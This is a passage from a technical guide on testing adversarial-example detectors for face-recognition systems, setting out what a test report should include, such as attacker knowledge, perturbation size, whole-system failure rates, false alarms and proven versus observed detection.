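Adding checks helps less if they fail on the same images. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but up to 10% if they were not. An attacker who knows about both checks will look for images that pass both, so testers need to attack the complete system.

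### What a test report should contain

Any attack that works proves a weakness, but an attack that fails may simply have been too weak. A report on an adversarial face detector should therefore contain enough detail for others to judge how hard the testers tried:

- **What the attacker knew.** The report should give separate results for attackers who know only the matcher and for attackers who also know the detector, its threshold and any purifier.
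- **How large the changes were.** This means the norm and the limit for each attack, or a suitable measure for warps and patches, together with the attack's success rate against the undefended matcher.
- **How often the whole system failed.** In one of Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, 33.6% of detector-aware attacks changed the class and the detector caught 91.6% of those, so 2.8% of all attempts succeeded. For a system with a purifier, the count should include flagged faces that still fail to match after purification.
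- **What the false alarm rate was at the same threshold.** A detector that flags everything also catches every attack.
- **Which results have a proof.** The report should state the size of change that the proof covers and the conditions it depends on, and keep proven detection separate from detection observed in tests.
- **What the results imply for a matcher without a detector.** If robust detection at size $\epsilon$ would imply a matcher far better than any known one at $\epsilon/2$, the testers should look for stronger attacks before they publish.
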